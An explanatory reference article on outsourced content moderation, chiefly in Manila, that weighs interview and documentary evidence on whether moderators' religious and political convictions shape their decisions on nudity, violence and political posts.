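# How outsourced content moderators judge violence, nudity and politics: fieldwork from Manila and other hubs

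## How outsourced moderation works and where a moderator's convictions can enter

Commercial content moderation is the paid review of users' posts against a platform's rules, usually by a contractor's staff. These reviewers decide whether a photograph, video or comment stays up, for companies such as Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram) and TikTok. Roberts (2014) coined the term in *Behind the Screen*, a doctoral dissertation in information science, to distinguish the job from the work of volunteers who had long kept order in online communities. According to a description of Roberts's 2019 book of the same title, more than 100,000 people do this work, sometimes judging thousands of items a day.

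Many outsourced moderators work in hubs, which are cities or countries where contractors run moderation or similar office work for foreign companies. Manila is one of the best known. Some moderators there have described the job in religious terms, such as a fight against sin, and others elsewhere have had to judge posts about political conflicts in which they had a side. Such beliefs could affect what platforms remove, and also the software that companies train on moderators' decisions. But a belief can change a decision only where the moderator has some choice.

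### From a flag to a decision

In an invented case, a user in Brazil posts a photograph on Facebook of an oil painting that shows the country's president naked. Software checks the post first. According to Meta's *How review teams work*, automated systems remove a large amount of violating material, often before anyone sees it, and human reviewers handle what the software misses or cannot resolve. Another user who dislikes the painting can also report, or "flag", the post, which can send it to the same reviewers.

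Software then assigns the post to a moderator and sets its place in the queue. It routes posts by subject and language, as Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* explains, and ranks them by how much harm they could do, how fast people are sharing them and how likely they are to break a rule. A painting would probably rank low for harm, but it could move up the queue if many people shared it quickly.

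How a report is routed matters more here than how it is ranked. Meta lets reviewers anywhere in the world judge adult nudity, because the task requires no knowledge of the language. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) already described this practice, contrasting nudity reports with posts in Tagalog, a major language of the Philippines, which go to a Tagalog speaker. So if the system files the painting under nudity, it may go to a reviewer in Manila who doesn't know who the Brazilian president is. If the system files it under bullying, it should go to someone who reads Portuguese and may well have voted for or against him. Reviewers' beliefs about decency would therefore probably affect decisions on pictures from all over the world, while their political loyalties would mainly affect decisions on disputes closer to home.

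The painting is now in a contractor's queue. Aapti Institute's *Engineered precarities* (2026), a study of how software manages this kind of labour, describes queues in which workers must submit each task before moving to the next, while the system measures their speed and accuracy. The reviewer can search the rules and open Meta's on-screen definitions of particular words. She can leave the painting up, remove it, or escalate it to subject specialists in Meta's Global Operations or Content Policy teams.

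An auditor later reviews some of her decisions. Her accuracy score is the share of these on which the two agree, and a low score can lead to a warning or dismissal. Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019) reports that an outside advisory group found the company's auditing well designed, "if executed as described". That finding doesn't cover how well contractors carried out the audits. The score also measures only agreement with a colleague, so where a rule is vague and reviewer and auditor share a belief, their common reading of the rule will count as accurate.

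If she removes the painting, the user can appeal for a second decision. Either way, her judgment is recorded. A recorded human or machine judgment on an item is a *label*. Companies use labels to train or test a *safety classifier*, a model that predicts whether a text, image or video breaks a given policy. For chatbots, a *refusal label* records that an AI model should decline a request, or that a given refusal was right or wrong. Meta trains its technology on every decision its reviewers make.

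People do less of this work than they used to. In March 2026 Meta announced that over a few years it would rely less on outside vendors and keep people for the riskiest decisions, as The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026) reported. Later that year heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, relaying the Financial Times, reported that language models had taken over half of human review requests. In Meta's own tests, the models made 13 percent fewer errors than people. Some of its employees disagree. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, relays their complaints to the Guardian that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English. The models learned in part from earlier human decisions on appeals, so any bias in those decisions may persist after the moderators'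 jobs are gone.

### Who writes the rules and who employs the reviewer

The platform writes the rules, but the moderators who apply them usually work for another company. "Platform rules" means both the public standards that any user can read and the longer internal instructions that moderators must apply. Specialists at the platform company draft them. Some of TikTok's specialists worked in Dublin and were among the staff whose jobs the company moved to cut in July 2026, according to a union letter quoted in infoLibre's *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*.

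Companies keep their internal moderation rules confidential. Two of their reasons, according to Roberts, are that users would game the rules if they knew them and that competitors would learn from them. She also describes a 2012 leak in which workers on oDesk, a website for online piecework, gave the journalist Adrian Chen the manual they used to screen posts for Facebook. It had special procedures for animal abuse, child abuse, gore and racist imagery, and was far more detailed than the public guidelines. Anyone who wants to show that a moderator broke a rule needs the internal rules, because the public guidelines may not settle the case.

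Meta stated in January 2022 that its partner companies employed over 15,000 reviewers, working at more than 20 sites and in over 50 languages. Accenture is one of these partners, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Roberts found moderators in the platforms' own offices (though often on a contractor's payroll), in small firms that manage brands online, on piecework websites that pay as little as one cent per image, and in call centres, which matter most for the Philippines.

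### Why the work went to the Philippines

Call-centre companies in the Philippines could add moderation to their existing business. Roberts points out that they already had the networks and round-the-clock shifts, so they could easily take on queues of images. There were also many such companies. *A Nation on the Line* (Padios, 2018), a study of Philippine call centres, traces the industry's growth from a few hundred employees in 1997 to 240,000 in 2006 and 1.1 million in 2015. By 2011 the country had overtaken India as the world's call-centre capital.

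English was a large part of the Philippines' appeal to foreign firms. The United States took the islands from Spain in 1898, and its colonial government introduced American schooling and instruction in English. A century later the country could present itself as an English-speaking alternative to India, and successive governments added tax incentives and infrastructure, according to *'I feel like I dug my own grave'*, a BBC report reprinted by MyJoyOnline.

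The other part was pay. Padios begins with a cousin who gave up a nursing career in 2006 for a call-centre job at 15,000 pesos a month, roughly $300 at the time and more than her friends earned in accounting or architecture. An American screening firm in 2010 paid $8 to $12 an hour, according to a New York Times article that Roberts quotes, and even the lower rate comes to about $1,400 for a month of full-time work. The comparison is crude because the jobs and years differ, but it shows how the same wage could be cheap for a client in California and attractive to a Filipino graduate. Investors still expect "a competitive cost structure", among other things, the head of the industry's trade association told Tabile (2026) in an interview for *IBPAP cautiously optimistic for IT-BPM sector in 2026*.

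Philippine outsourcing employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and earned some $40 billion. The BBC puts that at about a tenth of the economy, while SunStar's *IT-BPM eyes $42B exports, near 2 million jobs in 2026* puts it at more than eight percent. Contact centres employed 1.68 million of these workers, according to Daily Tribune's *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (2026), which lists "trust and safety", the trade's name for moderation and related work, among their established services. These totals don't separate moderators from people who answer phones, so they show only the size of the labour pool. That pool may stop growing, since the trade association's scenarios for 2028 range from 2.14 million jobs down to 1.85 million, according to Daily Tribune's *IBPAP unveils 2028 strategy for AI, jobs and higher-value services* (2026).

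The client pays for a reviewer's hours and for her ability to judge by somebody else's standards. Roberts stresses that moderators must know the tastes of a site's audience and the culture the platform comes from, both of which may be very far from where they work. A reviewer in Manila is supposed to ask whether the painting breaks the platform's rules, not whether it would offend her parish, but it is hard to tell when the two judgments have merged.

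### Four ways a conviction can bear on the work

The four terms below are this reference's own working division and not an established scheme from research on moderation. To illustrate them, suppose that the platform's rules ban photographs of naked adults and allow nudity in paintings. (The rule is as invented as the post.)

*Conviction as motive* is a religious or political belief that explains why a moderator does the job or endures it. Suppose a devout reviewer sees her work as protecting children from sin. She applies the rule on paintings to an oil painting of the president and leaves it up. Her faith may help her endure the next beheading video, but it did not affect her decision on this post. An interview can establish such a motive because she knows her own reasons best, although people sometimes make their reasons sound better to an interviewer.

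In *conviction as interpretation*, a reviewer's belief settles a borderline item, a post on which trained reviewers may disagree because the rules are silent, vague or in conflict. If the oil painting were instead a digital picture so smooth that it could be a painting or a doctored photograph, the devout reviewer might call it a photograph and remove it, while a colleague who loves political satire might call it a painting and keep it. Neither would have broken a rule. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes automating decisions on posts that are highly likely to break the rules so that people can concentrate on those that need context, so human reviewers probably see a disproportionate share of borderline posts.

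To show that reviewers are interpreting a rule, a researcher needs the picture, the wording of the rule that leaves room for judgment, and the decisions of several reviewers whose beliefs are known. A single deletion proves very little, because haste could also explain it. If devout reviewers removed such pictures clearly more often than secular colleagues with the same training, belief would be a good explanation.

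An *override* is a decision made against a clear rule because the moderator's own belief differs. For example, a moderator might delete the oil painting, with its frame and brushstrokes visible, because a naked president disgusts her or because she voted for him. This is the most serious of the four charges and the hardest to prove. Proof requires the item, the rule in force that day (the rules change, and moderators receive regular updates), the decision, and some reason to think that belief was the cause. A log of deletions is not enough, because a tired moderator working against the clock can mistake a painting for a photograph.

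*Compliance against conviction* means applying a rule that the moderator thinks is wrong. She finds the painting obscene but leaves it up because the rules allow it. On a stricter platform that bans all nudity, the colleague who loves satire would delete it and regret it. Identifying such a case again requires the item, the rule and the decision, along with evidence of what the moderator believed, preferably from before she decided.

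Moderators' testimony about these last two is not equally credible. A worker with an accuracy score to protect has good reason to claim that she always follows the rules. Admitting that she overrode a rule could get her fired, so that admission is somewhat more credible, though she may still misremember the post or the rule.

One moderator can also fit several of these descriptions in a single shift. For example, a devout reviewer may have a religious motive, follow nine rules she dislikes and override a tenth.

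### What different kinds of source can establish

Most of the testimony about moderators' convictions comes from interviews and film, and very little comes from long observation inside a workplace, which would suit the question best. In ethnography, a researcher spends months or years among a group of people, watching and often joining in their daily life, and records what they do as well as what they say about it. Padios worked this way, and applied and trained for a customer-service job herself. In training, she saw instructors teach agents to play down Filipino traits that might distract American callers. Among the employees, she found an equally strong insistence on Filipino identity and talk of an America in decline, which an outsider who interviewed only the trainers would have missed.

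Moderation is harder for researchers to enter. Employers frequently make moderators sign non-disclosure agreements, and Microsoft and Google both declined to let a reporter from the American broadcaster NPR speak to theirs. Roberts put up flyers in Iowa, near a firm that did this work, and got no volunteers. For the dissertation, Roberts interviewed seven people, two of them managers, in person or over Skype. Some reported no real harm from the job, then immediately described how it was affecting them. A moderator may likewise sincerely say that her faith stays out of her decisions and be wrong. In an interview of an hour or two, away from the office, the researcher can't check her answer against the queue she moderates.

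Journalists usually have even less time with each person, but they sometimes obtain documents. The manual that Chen published contained a rule. Proving an override requires knowing the rule, among other things, and interviews rarely provide it. Reporters also look for striking cases, which are little help in judging how often such things happen.

Documentary film preserves the speaker's tone and face, and perhaps the room, which a transcript loses. But a director can cut from a moderator talking about sin to a picture she never judged, and the audience will connect the two. Unless the film also gives the rule and her decision on a picture she did judge, it documents only her motive.

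## Sarah T. Roberts's interviews with moderators in Manila and the United States

As far as Roberts knew, she was the first to collect evidence from moderators for an academic study. She based her dissertation on seven interviews between June 2012 and January 2013, none of them with people in the Philippines. She wanted to go to Manila next, partly because the Western moderators she had met often dismissed their counterparts there. Her 2019 book draws on interviews in both Manila and the United States.

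The American interviews are more directly relevant to how moderators' beliefs affect their decisions. Moderators describe two rules they thought were wrong, and one describes applying her own standard to readers' comments.

### Whom Roberts interviewed and how she found them

Three of the seven had worked at a large Silicon Valley company where users post videos. Roberts calls it MegaTech and gives the moderators pseudonyms too, because several people broke non-disclosure agreements by talking to her. Max Breen, 24, had left a year earlier. His friend Josh Santos, also 24, was in the last week of a one-year contract, and Caitlyn Brooks, 23, had been there for three months. Roberts reached them through a contact who realised that an acquaintance did this kind of work.

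Two other interviewees worked for OnlineExperts, a Canadian firm whose 260 or so staff work from home, moderating comments and running social media pages for clients. Roberts had emailed several such firms without an introduction, and Rick Roth, a Canadian manager living in Mexico who had started out as a moderator, agreed to talk. The firm also gave her a list of moderators, and she interviewed one who lived in Scotland.

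The last two interviewees came from a news site that Roberts calls YouNews. One was an executive. The other, Melinda Green, had judged readers' comments there in 2007 and 2008. She had got the job through her partner, who held a senior position at the company and was in the room when Roberts interviewed Green.

These recruitment routes affect how strong the interviews are as evidence. Breen had recommended Santos for the job, so any agreement between them counts for less than agreement between strangers. An employer who lists moderators for a researcher is also unlikely to include his unhappiest worker. Roberts pointed out that the people she could reach were mostly English-speaking Westerners in relatively good positions, and that she interviewed nobody from a call centre in a distant country.

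Roberts's list of thirteen main questions covers such things as hiring, training, the working day and how the job made people feel. None is about religion, politics or disagreement with the rules, although she left herself free to follow a conversation wherever it went. A moderator's complaint about a rule is therefore somewhat stronger evidence than it would be if she had asked every interviewee for complaints. If an interviewee never mentions church, that is probably because the subject didn't come up.

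Roberts used grounded theory, in which a researcher builds an explanation from the interviews instead of testing one she already holds. This method suits a subject that nobody has studied. But interviews with seven people can show only that something happens, and measuring how often it happens requires a different kind of study.

### What Roberts reports from Manila

The Eastwood Mall in Quezon City, part of Metro Manila, has a monument to outsourcing workers, three metal figures with headsets and briefcases. Roberts interviewed a group of moderators in a café a few steps away, according to Jacobin's *The Internet's Invisible Cleanup Crew*, a review of her book. The reviewer writes that the Filipino workers in the book took moderation jobs when more competitive call-centre positions weren't available. The Americans had much the same economic reason for starting. Santos had been waiting tables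 for a third of the pay, and MegaTech was the only place that gave Breen an interview.

In *Meet the people who scar themselves to clean up our social media*, Roberts describes a young woman who works high up in a Manila office block, at night because she moderates during the West's waking hours. She clicks "ignore" or "delete" for each image on her screen, perhaps thousands of times in eight hours. When the night shift ends, some of Manila's moderators go to a TGI Fridays downstairs, where happy hour starts at seven in the morning.

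The users she judges are mostly far away, and so are the companies whose policies she enforces. Roberts writes that these policies often favour the platforms and their values. Roberts doesn't name or quote the woman, or mention faith or politics. The article is a short opinion piece for the release of *The Cleaners*, a documentary on Manila's moderators for which Roberts was an academic adviser. Its description of the woman would fit a believer or an atheist, so the omission of religion doesn't show that it played no part in the work.

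The dissertation has some evidence about the values Filipino moderators had to learn, but it comes from their employers. Roberts read the websites where Philippine contractors advertised for clients. The contractors described Filipino workers as hard-working, familiar with American English and popular culture, and happy in an American working environment. In effect, they were advertising their workers' ability to judge by someone else's standards.

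The websites are good evidence of what contractors thought American clients wanted to hear. They can't show whether a moderator in Manila came to share the norms she had learned, or how she handled a picture when those norms conflicted with her upbringing. Interviews can reveal more about this, though less than watching people work. Yale University Press calls the book the first extensive ethnographic study of the industry, in a description reprinted in Information & Culture's *Book Reviews, Volume 55 Issue 1*, but according to the same description, Roberts based it on interviews.

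### Blackface

At MegaTech, Breen judged 1,500 to 2,000 videos a day, or one every 14 to 19 seconds over an eight-hour shift. He reviewed them in batches of ten. The software broke each video into about thirty still images, so he seldom had to watch one, and he knew the keyboard shortcuts so well that a decision could take him a second or two.

When moderators were unsure about a video, they could send it to a second queue, called Tier 2, where the team discussed whether it broke the policy. At least some borderline decisions therefore did not rest on one person's conscience. Security and Policy, a team of permanent employees, wrote the confidential rules and met with the moderators once a week.

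One of those rules concerned blackface, the practice of darkening one's skin to play a black person, which has long been used for racist mockery in American entertainment. MegaTech did not treat blackface as hate speech by default. Breen thought this was wrong and told Roberts that he'd had "probably ten meltdowns" about it. He said the policy staff always let him have his say but never changed the rule.

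If Breen left blackface videos up, he was following a rule he disagreed with. He knew the rule and objected to it openly while he was still applying it, which is better evidence of his belief than a recollection alone. By the time of the interview, he no longer had an accuracy score to protect. He did have grievances about how MegaTech treated its contractors, but they have little to do with blackface. Breen describes the rule and the argument in the interview, but never a particular video he had to decide on.

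Even so, Breen probably complied most of the time. If he had been quietly deleting blackface clips, he would have been unwise to draw attention to the subject week after week, and he would have had less reason to fight for a new rule. But the words "by default" leave room for exceptions. A blackface clip with an insulting caption might have counted as hate speech on other grounds, and Breen's convictions may have made him quicker than his colleagues to find such grounds. To find out, someone would have to compare his decisions on blackface clips with those of a colleague who didn't mind the rule.

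### War footage from Syria and Mexico

Santos told Roberts that MegaTech kept up footage of murders, hostages and interrogations from the war in Syria but removed what he considered the exact same content from the drug war in Mexico. He and a colleague were upset and complained. The policy staff answered that the drug war wasn't newsworthy enough, and they gave the same answer about a small conflict in Russia.

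Brooks confirmed the rule, saying that moderators had to leave up nearly all footage from Syria, with an age restriction on the most graphic videos, but would have had to take down similar footage from Mexico. She didn't know why. She and Santos worked on the same team at the same time, so they might have picked up the story from each other, but both applied the rule every day and are unlikely to have been wrong about it.

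Their decisions on a Mexican video would have been the same, and for Santos this would have been compliance against conviction. As with Breen, he describes no single video that he removed. Brooks expressed no conviction either way. She admitted that she didn't really understand the conflicts she was seeing and would have had to read up on them outside work. When she kept a Syrian video up, she was following a rule whose purpose she knew only roughly, as a way of giving people there a voice. (She was also new to the job and grateful for it, so she may have had objections that she kept to herself.)

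Santos believed that MegaTech treated the two wars differently because one member of the policy team cared passionately about the Middle East. If he was right, the political convictions of someone who wrote the rules affected what MegaTech removed. A policy writer with strong feelings about Syria affects the videos in every moderator's queue, while a moderator with the same feelings can affect only her own. The four-way division in the previous section leaves out this influence because it covers only moderators.

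But Santos was guessing at a colleague's motives, and there are other explanations. Breen said that during the Arab uprisings of 2011 MegaTech kept gory footage up, behind a warning, because activists in those countries had nowhere else to post it. Santos mentioned that in Mexico people on both sides of the drug war were uploading the videos. A policy writer could argue that a killing filmed by a witness who wants the world to know differs from one filmed by killers who want to frighten people. Santos partly concedes this when he grants that the Mexican videos were uploaded for a different reason. Roberts worries that a company that chooses among wars like this could easily end up supporting American foreign policy, whether or not it means to.

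If Santos followed the rule, he acted against his own opinion. A researcher who had only a list of the videos MegaTech deleted would see that videos of Mexican killings came down and videos of Syrian killings stayed up. She might well conclude, wrongly in his case, that the moderators sympathised with the Syrians.

Whether a deletion followed the rules also depended on when it was made. Santos recalled that MegaTech used to let al-Qaeda's videos stay up, until a newspaper article (he thought in the New York Times) embarrassed the company into writing a policy on foreign terrorist organisations. A moderator who deleted a peaceful-looking al-Qaeda video out of disgust would have been overriding the rules before that policy but following them afterwards.

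### Scripture in the comments

Green had less guidance at YouNews, and her own standards had more influence on her work. She moderated comments under news stories for forty hours a week from her home in Los Angeles. Filters caught the common swear words, and she dealt with what they missed, including many slurs and Bible verses.

Green described herself to Roberts as queer and an atheist. Commenters regularly quoted scripture to tell gay people they were going to hell. Green called this using religion as a weapon, and said she looked for it first and didn't tolerate it. "Someone else might think that's okay," she added. Deleting and reporting were her only tools, so she presumably deleted these comments.

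Green's convictions seem to have shaped how she interpreted comments. She believed that quoting scripture to hurt people was unacceptable even where a comment contained no profanity, and she applied that belief to her queue. She recognised that another moderator might have decided differently. A devout colleague could have read the same comment as a sincere, if unkind, warning and left it up.

The classification depends on a rule that Green doesn't quote. If YouNews explicitly banned attacks on gay readers, she was enforcing the rules, and her atheism made no difference. If it explicitly allowed religious condemnation, she was overriding them. Interpretation fits best because she presented the decision as her own judgment and complained elsewhere in the interview about how little support she had. She was recalling the job some four years after leaving it. Even so, her testimony goes further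 than Breen's or Santos's because it covers deletions as well as a rule she disliked.

Roth had seen the same problem as a manager. OnlineExperts moderated for news sites with very different policies, and its staff sometimes worked for several of them in one shift. A comment that a strict Canadian newspaper would want removed might be acceptable to the next client. The interview took place on Christmas Eve 2012, soon after a gunman had killed children and staff at a school in Connecticut. At the time, moderators had to leave up comments about guns that they found repellent because the client permitted them.

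Roth said some people couldn't put their beliefs aside and moderate well. This comes close to saying that moderators let their beliefs override the rules, but he gives no example of a wrongly deleted comment. He may have meant people who made the right decisions and then lost sleep over them, which would also worry a manager.

He also said that there was no point in asking applicants whether they could set their beliefs aside, "because everybody says they can do that". Researchers have reason to discount the same assurance when moderators give it in interviews. Some moderators who couldn't cope also left the firm, so a researcher who talks only to current staff will probably undercount them.

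### Pride, duty and the "sin eater"

Moral conviction also helped some of the Americans stay in the job. Breen said a sense of responsibility kept people from quitting on the spot, especially when they had to look at child abuse. He remembered a video call with an Interpol officer who explained how investigators had found a ten-year-old boy from a single photograph, which showed a shopping bag under his bed with the logo of a grocery chain in north-eastern France. Breen said it really helped to know such things were possible.

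Santos set up a faster way to report suicide threats to the authorities. He was proud of it and believed it had prevented nine deaths among some 800 videos, but he wondered whether bullying on MegaTech had driven some of these people to despair. In Western University's *Professor uncovers the internet's hidden labour force*, Roberts describes the moderators she studied as proud of sparing other people what they had to see themselves.

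The motive here was conviction, and as far as these interviews show, it had nothing to do with religion. A history graduate in California wanted to protect children from filth, so a Filipino moderator who wants much the same thing did not necessarily get the wish from her church. Her faith may still explain why she feels it so strongly, or why she describes it as she does.

Moderators' descriptions of the work can also mislead. Green, the atheist, told Roberts, "I used to call myself a sin eater." (In British folk custom, a family paid a sin-eater to eat a meal beside a corpse and so take on the dead person's sins.) Green meant that she was absorbing other people's hatred, and also that it did no good, because they would just post it somewhere else. She was so anxious to shield readers from it that she slipped out of her fashion classes to check the comments. Roberts could learn a good deal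 about Green's state of mind from the religious term but nothing about her religion, so an interviewer who hears a moderator in Manila speak of sin should probably ask what she means by it.

### What Western staff said about moderators abroad

Breen, Santos and Green all objected on moral grounds to something they had to judge or to the rule for judging it, so moral disagreement with a platform's rules isn't limited to Manila or to religious people. Santos said that MegaTech claimed a global viewpoint but based its rules on American values. His example was the removal of topless pictures that many Europeans would find unremarkable.

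The Americans had two advantages over the woman in the Manila office block. They already knew the culture behind the rules, while she had to learn it. They could also take their objections to the people who wrote the rules and be heard, though Santos thought that contractors had no real power to change anything. Roberts describes the Manila moderator as many time zones and "levels of influence" away from the platforms. She may have fewer ways to object openly to a rule she dislikes, but that alone doesn't show whether she follows it or quietly ignores it.

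Several of the Western interviewees nevertheless thought that culture interfered with moderation mainly when other people did it. Breen told Roberts that outsourcing to India or the Philippines doesn't work for rules based on American or Western European culture. His example was a team in India that had removed family beach photographs because the women were wearing bikinis. Green thought that a moderator in the Philippines would be "deeply ineffective" at catching slurs that users had disguised to get past the filters. Her doubt was about knowledge of American English rather than beliefs about decency.

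The bikini story would be an override if the rule clearly allowed such pictures and the Indian moderators knew it. But Breen was repeating a story from before he joined the company, and he doesn't say what instructions the team had received.

Santos had more direct experience of a later team in India. He said its members removed acceptable material and left up material that broke the rules. He attributed this to cultural differences, but also said that they were new and that MegaTech had trained them less thoroughly than his own team. Strict views on decency would explain why they removed too much, but not why they left up violations. Poor training seems a better explanation for that, although unfamiliar slurs or symbols could also have played a part.

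Santos also had a reason to resent the Indian team. MegaTech had sent it the spam and pornography, which he put at 60 to 70 percent of all the videos and which took a moderator half a second each to judge. His own daily count, which the company had been using to rate him, fell by more than half. The two teams now mostly judged different material, with hate speech and violence staying in California. To find out whether the Indian moderators really were stricter about bare skin, MegaTech would have had to train both teams the same way and show them the same pictures, and Santos doesn't mention it doing so.

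## The Cleaners: the 2018 documentary on moderators in Manila

*The Cleaners*, a documentary by the German theatre directors Hans Block and Moritz Riesewieck, showed many viewers a moderator in Manila for the first time. It opened at the Sundance Film Festival in January 2018 and aired on American television that November. In the film, a Catholic woman describes her job as a fight against sin, and a supporter of Rodrigo Duterte, then president of the Philippines, compares his work with the president's. The film also covers posts that platforms removed, including a painting of a naked Donald Trump. Some reviewers thought the moderators' beliefs were part of the reason for the removals.

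The film is good evidence that these moderators held such beliefs, but it provides much less evidence of why the posts were removed, partly because of how the directors had to make it.

### How the directors found and filmed the moderators

In March 2013 a video of a man raping a young girl spread on Facebook, where users shared it 16,000 times before the company removed it. Block and Riesewieck wondered how it had got there, and why they so rarely saw anything like it. They asked Roberts, who told them that people filtered the content, many of them in Manila. According to No Film School's interview with the directors, *'The Cleaners'* (2018), they wanted the research for a play and turned to film only after a lecture in Berlin brought calls from production companies. Riesewieck's book on the subject, *Digitale Drecksarbeit* ("digital dirty work"), appeared in 2017.

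The contractors were hard to identify because their staff had to use code names for clients. In PBS's *Filmmakers Navigate the Secretive World of Social Media Censorship* (2018), the directors recall that students helping them in Manila kept meeting people who worked on the "Honey Badger Project", which turned out to be Facebook. Someone photographed a member of the team talking to a worker, and the company circulated the picture with a warning that anyone who spoke to the filmmakers would be fired. Block told VICE that the non-disclosure agreements carried a penalty of €10,000.

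The directors spoke to 15 to 20 moderators, according to the Philippine news site Rappler. Five appear in the film, according to a pre-broadcast announcement by ITVS (2018), an American public-television organisation. The directors chose these five from people who were already willing to take a risk to talk. People who are proud of a job, or badly hurt by it, are probably more willing to do so than those who find it dull.

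Reports of how long the directors spent in the Philippines range from a few weeks to more than a year. Inquirer's *‘Cyber cleaners’ in PH* (2018) reports that the German crew spent almost a month on research and interviews. Cabana writes in *Film Review* that the directors began shooting in 2015 and spent the first eight months travelling between Berlin and Manila to track down the companies and get to know their employees. Riesewieck told Fortmann that it took about a year to understand the network of contractors (*In the Philippines Content Moderators Cleanse the Sins of the Digital World*, 2018), and the magazine südostasien reports that he did research in Manila for over a year.

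These figures probably measure different things. The month could be the length of a film crew's stay, the eight months a period of repeated trips, and the year a project that continued from Berlin between visits. The directors had less time in Manila than an ethnographer who spends a year in one place, but more than most journalists get, and they say they made friends with people before asking about the work.

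Lawyers helped the directors find a grey area in the contracts. For example, Block says, nobody can forbid a worker to talk about her psychological problems. In return, the film leaves out company names, contract details and the written guidelines. These omissions protected the moderators, but they also prevent the film from showing which rule applied to a disputed post.

The directors filmed the office scenes in an abandoned office where moderators had once worked, with the blue cubicles still standing, because contractors screened everyone who entered their buildings. They made a copy of the software and invited moderators to show how they worked. These moderators had left their jobs by the time the film was released. The moderators say "delete" and "ignore" aloud and explain their decisions, which they wouldn't have done on a normal shift. Cabana complains that the film never tells its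 viewers any of this.

When a moderator said "delete" in that office, nothing was removed from any platform. He was being filmed, and he had no quota to meet or auditor checking his decisions. Such a scene can show how a moderator remembers working, but not what he did with a particular post. The directors seem to have come closest to seeing real moderation when one of the men began working on his laptop at home in front of them, taking no more than two seconds for each image.

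The directors also let the moderators take part in developing the film. Riesewieck told PBS that he didn't want any moderator to compare their own job to Duterte's without knowing what that meant. He said the directors and moderators discussed politics a lot, and the moderators insisted on the comparison. It was therefore more considered than a chance remark, although the directors had plenty of opportunity to influence it.

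### What the moderators say about themselves

One moderator, a devout Catholic, calls herself a "sin preventer", according to VICE. The Los Angeles Times' *Chilling documentary ‘The Cleaners’ explores the costs of a corporately sanitized Internet* reports that she was raised deeply religious but was increasingly drawn to the explicit images she had to judge. She dreamed about them, and PARIS LA's *The Cleaners* quotes a moderator, evidently the same woman, who says they became her "guilty pleasure".

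The moderator's faith gives her a reason to do the job, and perhaps a reason to feel guilty about it. It is hard to tell whether her faith also affected her decisions, because the Church and the platforms agree about most of what she saw. Both would want pornography removed, so she could be following either when she deletes it. Only her decisions on pictures where they disagree, such as a nude that the platforms' rules allow, could show which she followed.

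No Film School goes further and says she deleted the Trump painting and a photograph of a drowned refugee child. But it also attributes the comparison with Duterte to her, while the Los Angeles Times and the Inquirer both attribute it to a man. It seems to have merged two people, so its account of who deleted the painting is weak evidence.

The man who supports Duterte describes his work as a kind of policing. Duterte had won the 2016 election on a promise to clean up the country. Police killed more than 5,500 people in his campaign against drugs by the government's own count, according to FRONTLINE's *If they are stubborn then we will kill them*, and masked gunmen reportedly killed thousands more. The man told the directors that a moderator is like a sniper who targets "users who are breaking rules of the application".

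By this description, he targets the people the rules tell him to target. His politics explain why he enjoys the job and what he thinks it is for, so he is another moderator motivated by conviction.

His comparison of himself with the president has been reported in more than one version. PBS quotes him as saying that Duterte is doing everything he can to keep the country safe and "I'm doing just the same in my job", which he explains as protecting the app's users. In *The price of a "clean" internet*, a TEDxCERN talk, Block and Riesewieck (2018) have a moderator say, "What Duterte does on the streets, I do for the internet." They had just told the audience that Duterte had people killed on the streets. The talk's version probably makes this moderator seem far more willing to ignore the rules than the longer quotation does.

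The film does include material that could test whether his politics affect his decisions. According to the Inquirer, at work he looks through photographs of people killed in the drug war, and he later parties with other Duterte supporters. A loyal supporter might well want such photographs to disappear. Deleting one for that reason would be an override or an interpretation, depending on the rule, but the Inquirer doesn't report what he did with the photographs or which rule applied.

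Sacrifice is another religious theme, though in published interviews the word comes mainly from the directors. Block told PBS that sacrifice brings social credit in Philippine culture and that moderators "sacrifice" themselves for the sinners of the online world. Riesewieck told Maier (2017), in *»Viele motivieren sich mit ihrer Religion«*, that they do so as Jesus did on the cross, except that they give up their mental health rather than their bodies. Buckmaster writes in *What I learned about social media moderation while making The Cleaners* that psychologists had told the directors people need such a story to bear the work. This would explain why moderators keep working despite having to watch beheadings, but not how they decide whether to delete a painting.

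One moderator in the film also describes something like a sacrifice, but sees no merit in it. She asks why she should make people think it is safe to go online when her own job isn't safe for her. "We are slaving ourselves," she says in a clip included in the podcast in Mozilla's *Everything in Moderation*.

Other moderators described themselves to the directors as policemen, lawyers or superheroes. One woman, whom they left out of the film, compared herself to Wonder Woman. Another moderator said the goal was to make the platform "as healthy as possible". In their talk, Block and Riesewieck note that Facebook also speaks of a healthy and safe platform, and that moderators used the same words in many of their interviews. The directors connect this language with a Christian mission to clean up the world's sins. Moderators may instead have picked it up in training, in which case their talk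 of keeping the internet clean may come more from the client than from the Church. Training and religion could also reinforce each other.

In the statements that reviewers and the directors quote, no moderator calls a specific rule wrong, whereas Breen objected to the rule on blackface and Santos to the one on Mexican war footage. This is weak evidence that the Filipinos agreed with the rules more than the Americans did, because Breen and Santos broke their non-disclosure agreements to tell Roberts about the rules, while the film's lawyers kept the guidelines out of it. Moderators who can't discuss a rule can't easily criticize it, so the film is a poor place to look for moderators enforcing rules they think are wrong.

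### The disputed pictures

#### Nudity

The American artist Illma Gore painted Donald Trump naked with a very small penis. After the picture went viral in 2016, Facebook removed it and shut down her page, which she partly relied on for income. According to The Daily Beast's *The Tortured Souls Cleansing the Internet of Illicit Sex and Violence* (2018), a young moderator told the directors that the "number one grave error" she could make was to approve a nude photograph, whatever the context.

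On her account, the rule explains such a deletion, and an atheist who had learned it would have removed the painting too. She may have had the rule wrong, since she was speaking of photographs and the internal instructions may have treated paintings such as Gore's differently. Even then, fear of wrongly leaving an image up would be a simpler explanation than faith. The Daily Beast quotes no similar warning from her about deleting a painting. Riesewieck told Maier that moderators in doubt delete too much rather than too little, which would make sense if wrongful deletions had milder consequences for them.

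Religion could still have played a part. A devout moderator might welcome a strict rule and never ask whether it covers art. But nobody quoted in accounts of the film admits to deleting the painting out of disgust or political sympathy. The Inquirer notes that the moderator who speaks about a healthy platform doesn't directly address the Trump picture.

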